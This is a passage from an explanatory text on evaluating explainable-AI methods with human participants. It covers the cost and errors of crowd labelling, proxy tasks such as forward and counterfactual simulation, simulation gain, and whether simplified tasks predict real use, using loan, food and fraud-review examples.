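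To measure this correlation, the researchers need to know which photographs contain the concept. They showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 images at a time and asked them to select the ones that contained, for example, a ground beetle. Each set took about 15 seconds and cost $0.06, with $0.05 going to the worker and $0.01 to the platform. One worker's label for one image therefore cost $0.004. Having three workers label each of 50,000 images would cost $600 per description, or $600,000 for the 1,000 descriptions in the study.

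The labels also contain mistakes. In a trial on five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", the researchers compared workers' labels with the known contents of the images and found that about 13% were wrong. This error rate is very damaging when a concept is rare. If lizards appear in 1% of the 50,000 photographs, a worker with this error rate who labelled them all would correctly mark 435 of the 500 lizard photographs, but would also mark 6,435 that have no lizard. Only about 6% of the marked photographs would contain a lizard.

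Rarity also makes random sampling inefficient. If the researchers picked 90 photographs at random, there would be a 40% chance that none of them contained a lizard, and the workers' labels would then reveal nothing about the description. Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling, which picks informative items more often and then corrects for having done so:

1. SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, makes a cheap guess about whether each photograph contains the concept.
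2. For each photograph, a program multiplies this guess by the neuron's activation, after expressing both as distances from their averages. The photograph's chance of selection is roughly proportional to the size of the product.
3. Workers label only the selected photographs.
4. Each label receives a weight that undoes the uneven selection. If a photograph was 20 times as likely to come up as in a random draw, its label counts one twentieth as much.

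The correction keeps SigLIP's mistakes from biasing the estimate, though the mistakes still make the sampling less efficient. With this method, the researchers needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as with random sampling to reach a similar error.

They dealt with workers' mistakes by asking more than one worker about each image and pooling the answers with Bayes' rule. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked. With a prior of 0.01 and an error rate of 0.13, the probability after k workers have all said "yes" is:

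P = (0.01 × 0.87ᵏ) / (0.01 × 0.87ᵏ + 0.99 × 0.13ᵏ)

The first term is the chance that the concept is present and every worker is right, and the second term in the denominator is the chance that it is absent and every worker is wrong. If two workers both say "yes", the probability that the concept is present is 0.0076 / (0.0076 + 0.0167), or about 31%, so two workers who agree that they see a lizard are more likely to be wrong than right. If three workers all say "yes", the probability is about 75%. If two say "yes" and a third says "no", it falls to 6%, but a majority vote would still record a lizard.

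Pooling the answers in this way cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about five, but only when SigLIP supplied a separate prior for each image. With a prior of 0.01 for every image, Bayes' rule did only about as well as a majority vote. Most of the saving therefore came from adding a model's estimates to the workers' answers, which is already a step towards replacing people with models.

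In the main study, two workers labelled 90 images for each description, which cost $0.72 per description and $720 for all 1,000. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and simpler pooling would have cost $108,000, or 150 times as much, because the two savings multiply (30 × 5). With these savings, rating a description cost less than producing it for at least one of the five methods. MAIA, a language-model agent, cost $181 in fees to describe 200 neurons, or about $0.91 each.

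*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the study, gives less impressive figures. Its trial covered ten neurons instead of five. Nine workers labelled each of 600 images per neuron, and their error rate was 23%.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Prior, when equal for all images | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability after two "yes" answers | 31% | 37% |
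| Probability after three "yes" answers | 75% | 66% |
| Saving from choosing images | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from pooling answers | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Images and workers per description | 90 images, 2 workers | 180 images, 3 workers |
| Cost of the main study | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the methods | $108,000 | about $90,000 |
| Expected error in the correlation, with SigLIP's help | about 12% | about 20% |

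In a workshop poster, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the combined saving at about 60 times, between the 150 times in the first version and the 40 times in the last. The later figures are the ones to use, and a fortyfold saving is still very large. But the researchers spent three times as much on the second study and expected a larger error, probably in part because the workers were less accurate than the first trial had suggested. A small trial on easy concepts can lead researchers to underestimate what a planned study will cost.

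### When workers make the same mistake

The pooling formula assumes that every worker has the same error rate on every image and concept, is as likely to miss a concept as to report one that isn't there, and makes mistakes independently of the others. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for errors caused by careless clicks, but not for those caused by ignorance. Most people recognise a lizard, but many can't tell a ground beetle from other black beetles, although the instructions told workers to look up words they didn't know. If three workers all believe that any black beetle is a ground beetle, their "yes" answers repeat the same mistake and aren't independent. The formula would still put the probability that the concept is present at 75%, and more workers with the same belief would push it towards 100%.

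In its appendix, *Beyond Top Activations* tests relaxing these assumptions by giving each combination of image and concept its own error rate, so that the formula can treat some questions as harder than others. The results were similar but slightly worse. The paper suggests that even nine ratings may be too few to judge how hard a particular image is, and a normal study would have only two or three.

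Agreement between raters also depended on who did the rating. In the ten-neuron trial, the workers' agreement was 0.395 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers rated a sample of the same images and reached 0.774. In the main study, the workers' agreement fell to 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other, partly because of carelessness and partly because some descriptions were impossible to apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which MAIA sometimes produced.

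SigLIP's priors may favour the winning method, Linear Explanations, because it used SigLIP to write its descriptions. When the researchers gave every image the same prior, Linear Explanations still came first for both networks, but its lead over another method, CLIP-Dissect, was not statistically significant for either. With SigLIP's priors, the lead was larger and significant for both. Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 barely changed the result, but SigLIP 2 is a newer version of the same model and may share its bias. Linear Explanations may well be the best of the five methods, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

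A larger budget would reduce the need for SigLIP's help. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, a mixture of workers and SigLIP is most accurate for between 100 and 1,000 ratings per description, and workers alone are most accurate above that. At $0.004 a rating, collecting more than 1,000 ratings would cost over $4 per description, compared with the $2.16 that the researchers spent.

More lay ratings can't make up for a lack of expertise, however. The researchers acknowledge that their workers might favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, and that comparing more complex descriptions may need expert raters. Experts don't have to rate everything, because their labels can be combined with crowd-sourced ones. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents a way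 to do this when measuring how well a model performs, and Meta uses the method on models in its products.

For the loan chart, the bank could use a few expert ratings to correct for lay people's leniency. Suppose it has 20 versions, and 500 lay people with the bias from the earlier example rate each of them. Ten loan officers rate one version, and the bank corrects the other 19 scores by the gap between the two groups' ratings of that version. The typical error of a corrected score would be about 3.4 points, compared with 3.2 points if ten officers rated every version. The correction would take only a twentieth of the officers' time. If lay people are more generous to some styles of chart than to others, the officers need to rate some charts of each style.

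## Simplified tasks and what each one measures

When people rate the loan chart from 0 to 100, the bank learns how much they like it. To learn what they can do with the chart, the bank has to give them a task. Researchers mainly use four tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and finding the intruder. An explanation can do well in each task even when participants understand very little about the model.

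### Choosing the better explanation

For a binary forced choice, the bank could show participants the refused applicant's chart next to the rule "refuse if debt exceeds half of yearly income". If 70% of them pick the chart, the bank knows people prefer it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the task as a way to quantify face validity, or whether an explanation looks right. Pinto and Paquette point out that people can choose the explanation that matches their intuitions. In their view, the task roughly measures plausibility, but not whether people understand an explanation or whether it is accurate.

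People can therefore prefer a false explanation to an accurate one. Suppose another bank's classifier relies mostly on postcodes. An accurate chart would show a large weight on the postcode. Most people would find that strange and might prefer an invented chart with a large weight on the applicant's debt.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, looked for a link between people's opinion of an explanation and their ability to use it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why a model had given its answer, and predicted the model's answer to an edited version of the same case. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is compatible with a modest link, but the study found no evidence of one. The study used ratings rather than forced choices, but both record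 opinions.

### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, participants predict the classifier's decisions, good or bad. They may have the chart on the screen, or they may have studied charts for other applicants beforehand. A high score shows that they can anticipate the classifier's decisions for applicants like those in the test.

Participants may not need to know what the model is for. In Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire about students who game a tutoring program, the features were coded v01 to v24 instead of named. Participants saw a student's actions as a grid of coloured squares and checked whether part of it matched one of the model's patterns, which were smaller grids. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that someone could get every answer right without knowing that the squares stood for students' actions.

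People can also predict well from a wrong theory. In the study by Baer and colleagues, some participants who accurately predicted the simulated AI's decisions described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. In the loan example, applicants with large debts might also tend to be new in their jobs. A participant who believes the classifier looks only at time in the job would then get most predictions right. The mistake would show only with applicants who have large debts and have been in their jobs for years, so the test should include some of them.

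### Counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal edited each case themselves and asked participants to predict the new output. They chose this over asking participants what would have to change to get a different output, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, because creative answers are harder to collect on a large scale.

For the refused applicant, the question might be what the classifier would decide if she paid off half her debt. If the weight for debt shrinks in proportion, it goes from −0.5 to −0.25 and the sum becomes −0.15, so the classifier still refuses. A participant who had noticed only that debt was the biggest problem might wrongly answer "approve". A high score suggests that participants know how much has to change to alter the decision, which is what a refused applicant would want to know.

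The loan chart supports this kind of reasoning because the classifier is a simple sum. With a more complex model, weights that describe one case may not show how the model will treat an edited version. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a model classed a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, but classed it as negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so its explanation did not indicate that replacing them would matter. After seeing explanations from LIME or another method, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right.

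The easiest shortcut is to always predict that the model will give the same answer as before. If only one edit in ten changes the output, this strategy scores 90%. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that the output stayed the same about half the time, which lowers the strategy's score to about 50%.

### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder task to test topic models, which find themes in large collections of documents. They represent each theme, or topic, as a list of words with probabilities. Mechanical Turk workers saw a topic's five most probable words, mixed with one word from a different topic, and picked the one that didn't belong. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If a topic has no clear theme, workers have to guess, and one in six will be right by chance.

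The score for a topic is the share of workers who find the planted word. For one topic, which included "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", seven of the eight workers picked "taxis". But "taxis" was one of the model's own words for that topic, not the planted word, so the topic got a very low score. Of the three kinds of topic model in the study, the one that was generally best at predicting the words of unseen documents had the topics that made least sense to the workers, so it would have been a mistake to choose a model by its predictions alone if people were going to read the topics.

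To use the task on loans, the bank could show participants four applicants whom the classifier rejected for the same main reason and one whom it rejected for a different reason. A participant who picks out the fifth applicant has seen what the other four have in common, but may not know how the classifier weighs that feature against others.

Participants can also find an intruder through a superficial difference. Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were common words in some other topic, so that workers couldn't spot them just because they were rare. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, took a similar precaution when testing features inside a small language model. Each question had five snippets of text, four of which activated the same feature. The words that activated it were highlighted, so the researchers highlighted random words in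 the fifth snippet too. They did the task themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time, against a chance level of 20%, but lay people might do worse.

Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intruder task as a form of forward simulation, because participants have to tell the model's real output from a corrupted version. Unlike the other tasks, it doesn't require giving participants an explanation. This helps when testing whether a model's internal features make sense to people, because a badly worded description can't spoil the result, but it is a drawback when the researcher wants to test the description itself.

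### Simulation gain

A score in forward or counterfactual simulation says little about an explanation until we know how well people do without it. Simulation gain is the difference:

simulation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

People can often predict a model's output by working out the right answer themselves. Suppose a classifier predicts whether applicants will repay their loans and is right 90% of the time. A participant who knows nothing about the classifier, but is right about 85% of applicants, simply answers the real question. With two possible answers, the participant and the classifier agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the rate of agreement is:

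0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

The participant would score 78% at "predicting the classifier". A team that showed such participants a chart, without a comparison group that saw no chart, might credit the chart with the whole score.

Researchers can make this strategy useless by choosing test cases so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. Agreement then falls to 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5, which is chance. Hase and Bansal balanced their forward test this way.

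Balancing works less well if people and models find the same cases hard. Suppose the participant still judges 85% of all applicants correctly, but only 60% of those the classifier gets wrong. The participant must then judge 87.8% of the others correctly, and would agree with the classifier on 64% of a balanced test without knowing anything about the classifier. A balanced test therefore still needs a group that sees no explanation. Balancing also makes the classifier look much worse than it is, which could mislead participants about how it normally behaves.

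The comparison is only fair if everything except the explanation stays the same. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question, a language model's answer and a second question, either with or without the model's explanation of its first answer. Some influential work on language models' explanations had measured accuracy only with the explanation, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adds the missing baseline. The baseline can change the conclusion. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), where other language models made the predictions instead of people, the explanations of two untrained base models gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

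### Explanations that give away the answer

A large gain can be meaningless if participants can read the answer off the explanation. The weights on the loan chart add up to −0.4, and the classifier refuses anyone whose sum is below zero. A participant who can add three numbers will get every forward simulation right while the chart is on the screen, but may be unable to predict what the classifier would do with the next applicant. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME's explanations even included the model's predicted output.

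Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that, in the extreme case, an explanation that only encoded the model's answer would get a perfect score. They avoided this problem by showing explanations only during practice and then testing people on new images without them. Hase and Bansal did the same in their forward test. In their counterfactual test, participants could see an explanation of the original case, but the question was about the edited one.

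Hiding the explanation makes the test partly a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 practice examples. Colin and colleagues therefore let people look back at the practice images while they answered. Whether to hide the explanation also depends on how people will use it. A loan officer would see the chart for every applicant, so a test without charts measures whether they have taught her how the classifier works, rather than whether she can use them.

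### Two early controlled experiments

Hase and Bansal ran the first study to combine these precautions. The 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers about two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing any explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. Guessing would have scored about 50% because the data were balanced, so participants had probably learned something from the examples or from the model's other answers.

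Five kinds of explanation then produced little improvement. Only two of the gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points for incomes, and a method that shows a similar known case raised it by 10 points in counterfactual tests. With 20 such comparisons, Hase and Bansal could expect about one significant result by chance. The uncertainty on most of the comparisons was around 10 points in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out that several of the methods help.

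Everyone also took the test first without explanations and then with them, on the same cases. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but people may also do better the second time from practice. Colin and colleagues criticise this order and instead gave each condition its own group of participants.

They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 in each group. In three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups also saw a map of the parts of each practice image that had influenced the classifier. One group saw no map, and another saw a map of whatever stands out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. This last map checked whether people do better merely because a map makes them pay more attention.

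| Average accuracy over three rounds | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |

Grad-CAM, one of six methods in the study, produced a 21-point gain for huskies and wolves. The researchers had trained that classifier to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and a map that highlights the snow makes this obvious. For the foxes, none of the six methods gave a significant gain. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which parts of an image the classifier used but not which features it detected there, which is little help when the two animals' ears and snouts look alike. The same method can therefore seem excellent or useless depending on the task.

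People did worse with the uninformative map than with no explanation in only two of the three tasks, by 3 or 4 points, and the groups were small. This is weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but it does suggest that Grad-CAM's gain did not come from extra attention.

### What simplification removes

All these experiments simplify the work that a real user would do. Researchers usually do this in five ways:

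- **Fewer features.** A real loan file has dozens of entries, and an officer has to find the ones that matter. With three features, there is nothing to search for. Colin and colleagues object to studies that shorten complicated explanations for the participants' benefit, because being hard to read is one of the things that can be wrong with an explanation.
- **Everyday subjects.** Familiar subjects remove the specialist terms and unfamiliar numbers that the real user has to cope with. They also let participants fall back on what they already know. Chang and colleagues removed all names of people and places from their topics, because early participants had needed too much general knowledge.
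- **Invented scenarios.** If nobody will lose a loan, participants have little reason to be careful, and they have no colleagues or records to consult. The advantage is control. Baer and colleagues invented both the curves and the AI that classified them, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was and participants had no prior knowledge to rely on.
- **A practice phase.** Baer and colleagues gave people 20 practice questions and showed them the AI's decision after each one. Someone who meets an AI system at work may get no such lesson, and a refused applicant may see only one decision. The choice of practice examples also affects the score. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, tested 100 people and found that they predicted an image classifier better if a program had chosen the examples to suit the gaps in each person's knowledge.
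- **The true answer supplied.** Hase and Bansal told participants the correct label of each practice case as well as the model's prediction. The loan officer can't know whether an applicant will repay, and judging when to doubt the classifier is the hardest part of her job. Colin and colleagues left out the true labels, which they considered unnecessary for learning to predict a model and a possible source of bias.

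A simplification does no harm if the real user doesn't face the difficulty that it removes.

### A study of dialogue with 200 lay people

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues simplified their task after a pilot study, as they describe in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024). In the pilot, 80 computer science students tried to predict the output of a model trained on medical data about diabetes. Some of them looked up the medical terms online or guessed, and they struggled to remember numerical thresholds that varied from case to case. For the main study, the researchers switched to predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and kept only some of the features, mostly categories such as occupation rather than numbers.

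They wanted to know whether people understand a model better if they can ask it questions. The 200 participants came from Prolific, and most of those in the final analysis rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or lower. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants judged whether each of ten people earned more than $50,000, without any information about the model.
2. In ten rounds of learning, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with explanations, and then predicted its output for a slightly altered version of the same person. One group got all the explanations at once in a written report. The other group got them in a chat window by clicking on questions from a list, such as which attributes mattered most.
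3. They saw the ten people from the first phase again and predicted what the model would say about each, with no explanations.

The group that chose its own questions did better in the last phase. The reported statistics imply about a 65% chance that a randomly chosen person from this group scored higher than a randomly chosen person from the other. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, so asking people to rate their own understanding would not have revealed the effect.

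The study does not measure simulation gain, because both groups saw explanations. It supports letting people choose their questions, but it can't show that either format is better than no explanation. Comparing the first phase with the last doesn't show this either, because the researchers scored the first phase against people's true incomes and the last against the model's predictions. Someone who judges incomes well would agree with the model much of the time even without an explanation.

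Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. One of their checks used a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always ranked as least important. They excluded anyone who used it to justify a prediction in the last phase. This check excludes people who weren't paying attention, but also people who tried and failed to understand the explanations. The final groups had 54 and 53 members, so the exclusions probably didn't favour either format much. However, both groups may have understood the model better than the public would.

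Within the chat group, people who asked more questions about single attributes tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.51. The best performers most often asked what would happen if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same, yet both the best and the worst performers rated the answers to that question the least useful. Keener or quicker people may have asked more questions of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show that asking about single attributes raised their scores.

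### Confidence without accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used counterfactual simulation to test GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question, and predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up. They saw no explanations in the first phase and were given an explanation in the second. For each prediction, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short justification.

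The 28 volunteers were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level. Only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI, but 22 used language models regularly, so the group probably had a better idea than most people of how GPT-4 tends to answer.

With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. There were 100 follow-up questions of each of seven types:

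| How the researchers made the follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| Changed a premise to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Added a supporting fact | 76% | 82% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

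Hong and Roth have weak evidence for their conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. If all the answers were independent, the typical error of the overall gain would be about 2.6 points, which is more than the gain itself. Participants saw the explanations in the second phase, so some of the improvement may also come from practice.

The type of follow-up question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, while the largest gain from explanations was 6 points. Many participants assumed that the robot would repeat its first answer, which works well when the follow-up is almost the same question but fails when it changes a premise, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. Participants did worse than chance on such questions.

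The written justifications help explain why people became so much more confident. When an explanation stated a principle that also answered the follow-up question, participants applied it and were often right. But some relied on a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the robot's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive explanation can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

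## Whether a simplified task predicts real use

An explanation that helps people predict a model's output in a simplified task is useful to a bank only if it also helps the bank's loan officers. Researchers who use simplified tasks usually assume that it will.

### The argument for simplified tasks

Suppose the bank has to choose between the loan chart and a display of three similar past applicants. Crowd workers try both, and predict the classifier's decisions better with the chart. The argument for giving the officers the chart has two premises and a conclusion:

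1. The simplified task keeps the parts of the officers' work that determine which explanation is more useful.
2. Crowd workers attend to the explanations in the same way as officers would at work.
3. So the explanation that does better in the simplified task will also do better in real use.

The conclusion is only about how the two explanations rank. What the simplified task leaves out therefore biases the comparison only if leaving it out favours one explanation over the other. The same is true of lay raters' leniency.

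### Predicting a model and working with one

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues doubt that forward simulation preserves the important parts of real use, because people rarely have to predict a model's output in real life. They think being able to do so is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions with a model's help.

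A loan officer might predict the classifier's decisions perfectly without knowing which applicants would have repaid. Another might predict them badly but still catch a mistake, because the chart shows that the classifier gave heavy weight to a debt she knows the applicant has paid off.

For other users, prediction is much closer to their actual work. An auditor checking whether the classifier treats applicants fairly needs to know how it behaves, but doesn't use it to make loan decisions. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) accordingly list actual understanding among the most important measures for auditing and treat the joint performance of person and AI as irrelevant.

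Rong and colleagues suggest four features of a good simplified task: a close connection to the real world, participants who know something about the subject but not so much that it sways them, a manageable implementation, and links to earlier studies. A task with all four could still favour an explanation that works less well in real use. Rong and colleagues say that the link between such tasks and real applications is not yet very explicit.

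### Two experiments on the fat content of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument by using nearly the same explanations in two tasks. In both tasks, participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time.

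The AI gave two types of explanation. An example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar. A rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, such as avocado and bacon, which participants could use to reason about the fat content. Each person saw one type for 12 photographs and the other for the remaining 12, in random order.

In the first experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers and kept 183. In the second, participants decided for themselves whether the plate had that much fat. The researchers recruited 113 workers and kept 102. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both types of explanation.

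| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding with the AI (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the example-based explanations | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI more with examples | 58% | 35% |
| Trust with examples, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with rules, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers with examples when the AI was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers with rules when the AI was wrong | 41% | 48% |

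Most people preferred examples when they had to predict the AI's output, and rules when they had to make the decision themselves. The share who preferred examples differed by 25 percentage points between the experiments, with a typical error of about 7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and report that the same main results were significant.

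In the second experiment, people preferred rules to examples, but rules were also worse at helping them catch the AI's mistakes. With rules, they correctly answered only 48% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 63% with examples. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with rules (81%) and examples (78%).

These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 73% with rules and 74% with examples, so the two gaps nearly cancel out in the average. If both gaps are real, rules would give higher overall accuracy with an AI that is right more than five times in six, because people would see fewer of the mistakes that examples help them catch.

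Explanations of either type helped somewhat. Participants answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% with only its recommendations, and 74% with explanations as well. But 74% is no better than the AI would have done by itself.

### Attention to the explanations

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because people avoid mental effort when they can. Participants in the first experiment had to study the explanations to predict the AI, and they found the rules more demanding than the examples. In the second experiment, participants could simply accept the AI's recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so rather than work through a list of ingredients, and that some took the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. In the study by Ehsan and colleagues, the workers who were impressed by a robot's unlabelled numbers made a similar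 inference.

If this account is right, the premise about attention is false. A simplified task makes people study an explanation they might barely look at in real use.

A third study partly supported this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in a lab while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences resembled those of the people who predicted the AI's output, even though this group was making decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them.

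But graduate students in a lab differ from crowd workers in other ways, and eleven people is a very small sample. The students also agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of what happened online.

### Other reasons for the reversal

The two online experiments differed in more than the task. Only the people who predicted the AI's answers saw the true fat content, and the explanations stated the AI's recommendation only in the decision task. Any of these differences could have affected which type of explanation people preferred.

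Showing the true answer also created a shortcut. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would give the true answer would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64% with each type of explanation. No group made predictions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type helped. A test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect AI decisions, and a group that saw no explanations, might have better predicted the results of the decision task.

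The evidence is also stronger for preferences than for performance. The two explanations produced equal accuracy in the prediction task and no significant difference in overall accuracy in the decision task. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues as showing that performance in forward simulation does not predict how much explanations help with a real task. That is true of catching the AI's mistakes, where the two explanations differed by 15 points despite their equal accuracy in the prediction task. But this evidence comes from only one pair of explanations.

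A team that relied on preferences from the simplified task would have chosen the examples, which by luck were also better for catching mistakes. Preferences from the more realistic task would have led the team to choose the rules instead.

Even the decision task differed from real use. Buçinca and colleagues call it the actual task because an AI that judges food would be for the general public, so crowd workers are plausible users. But the workers looked at photographs for about ten minutes and didn't have to eat the food or keep to a diet. A person with a heart condition might check the AI more carefully, or might stop checking after a hundred meals. The researchers also scripted the AI's mistakes and placed them at the same six positions for everyone. Results could differ in subjects other than food, and with a real model, whose mistakes might follow a pattern that users learn to recognise.

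### Agreement among simplified tasks

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found much more consistency. They recruited 900 Mechanical Turk workers for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long to answer a question.

The workers read rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. The rules described either what an alien liked to eat or which medicines would treat it. The researchers chose aliens so that workers couldn't use prior knowledge. Each worker did forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and a third task, verification, which meant checking whether a given recommendation fitted the rules.

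The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same conditions appeared, and how many new concepts the rules introduced, for example by naming a combination such as "sunny and calm". Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about 1 second. Repeated conditions had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time instead of naming it once and reusing the name.

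These patterns were similar for food and medicine. Of 21 effects that were significant in at least one of the two settings, 19 clearly pointed in the same direction in both. Simulation was usually the fastest of the three tasks and counterfactual questions the slowest, but Lage and colleagues report that the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in all three.

This is good evidence that a designer can use any of the three tasks to learn which rules are hard to read. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in real use. Lage and colleagues suggest that people first simulated the system in order to verify a recommendation or work out the effect of a change. If so, the three tasks share their main step and should give similar results. The food and medicine questions also had the same logical structure, with different words.

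More importantly, all three tasks forced people to read the rules, whereas the participants judging plates of food could accept a recommendation and move on. The agreement between tasks therefore doesn't test the premise about attention. Lage and colleagues say that future work has to connect these tasks to real ones, such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

Participants' opinions also matched how long they took to answer. After each question, and before learning whether they were right, they rated how easy the explanation was to use, and they gave worse ratings to the kinds of rules that slowed them down. Lage and colleagues point out that this may be partly because slow questions reduced their hourly pay. People are also well placed to judge ease of use, since they have just felt how much effort the rules took. They don't feel the effect of an AI mistake they failed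 to notice, which may be why participants in the food decision task preferred the less protective explanation.

### A closer match to real fraud reviews

Results can change even between two versions of the same job. In an earlier study by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, and explanations appeared to make them significantly more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who include Jesus, tested the same analysts on new purchases in a more realistic set-up and found no evidence that the same three explanation methods helped beyond the model's score alone.

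Half of the purchases in the first study were fraudulent, but in the second the researchers used the real rate of 15%. They also let analysts pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers collected more decisions, added random and irrelevant explanations for comparison, and measured performance by the money lost through mistakes instead of by accuracy.

The rate of fraud alone can reverse a result. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch an extra 10% of the fraudulent purchases but block an extra 5% of the honest ones. The change in accuracy is:

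- with 50% fraud: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = +2.5 points
- with 15% fraud: 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 5 = −2.75 points

The same explanation, with the same effect on the analysts, looks helpful in the first test and harmful in the second. So a simplified task can lead to the wrong conclusion even if it requires the right skill and people pay a realistic amount of attention. The mixture of cases must also be realistic, or the researchers must correct for the difference.

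Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through the analysts' mistakes. If an analyst blocks an honest purchase of value v, the expected loss is v × (β + δλ), where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer's later business, and λ is the value of that business as a multiple of v. If an analyst approves a fraudulent purchase, the loss is αv, where α covers the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

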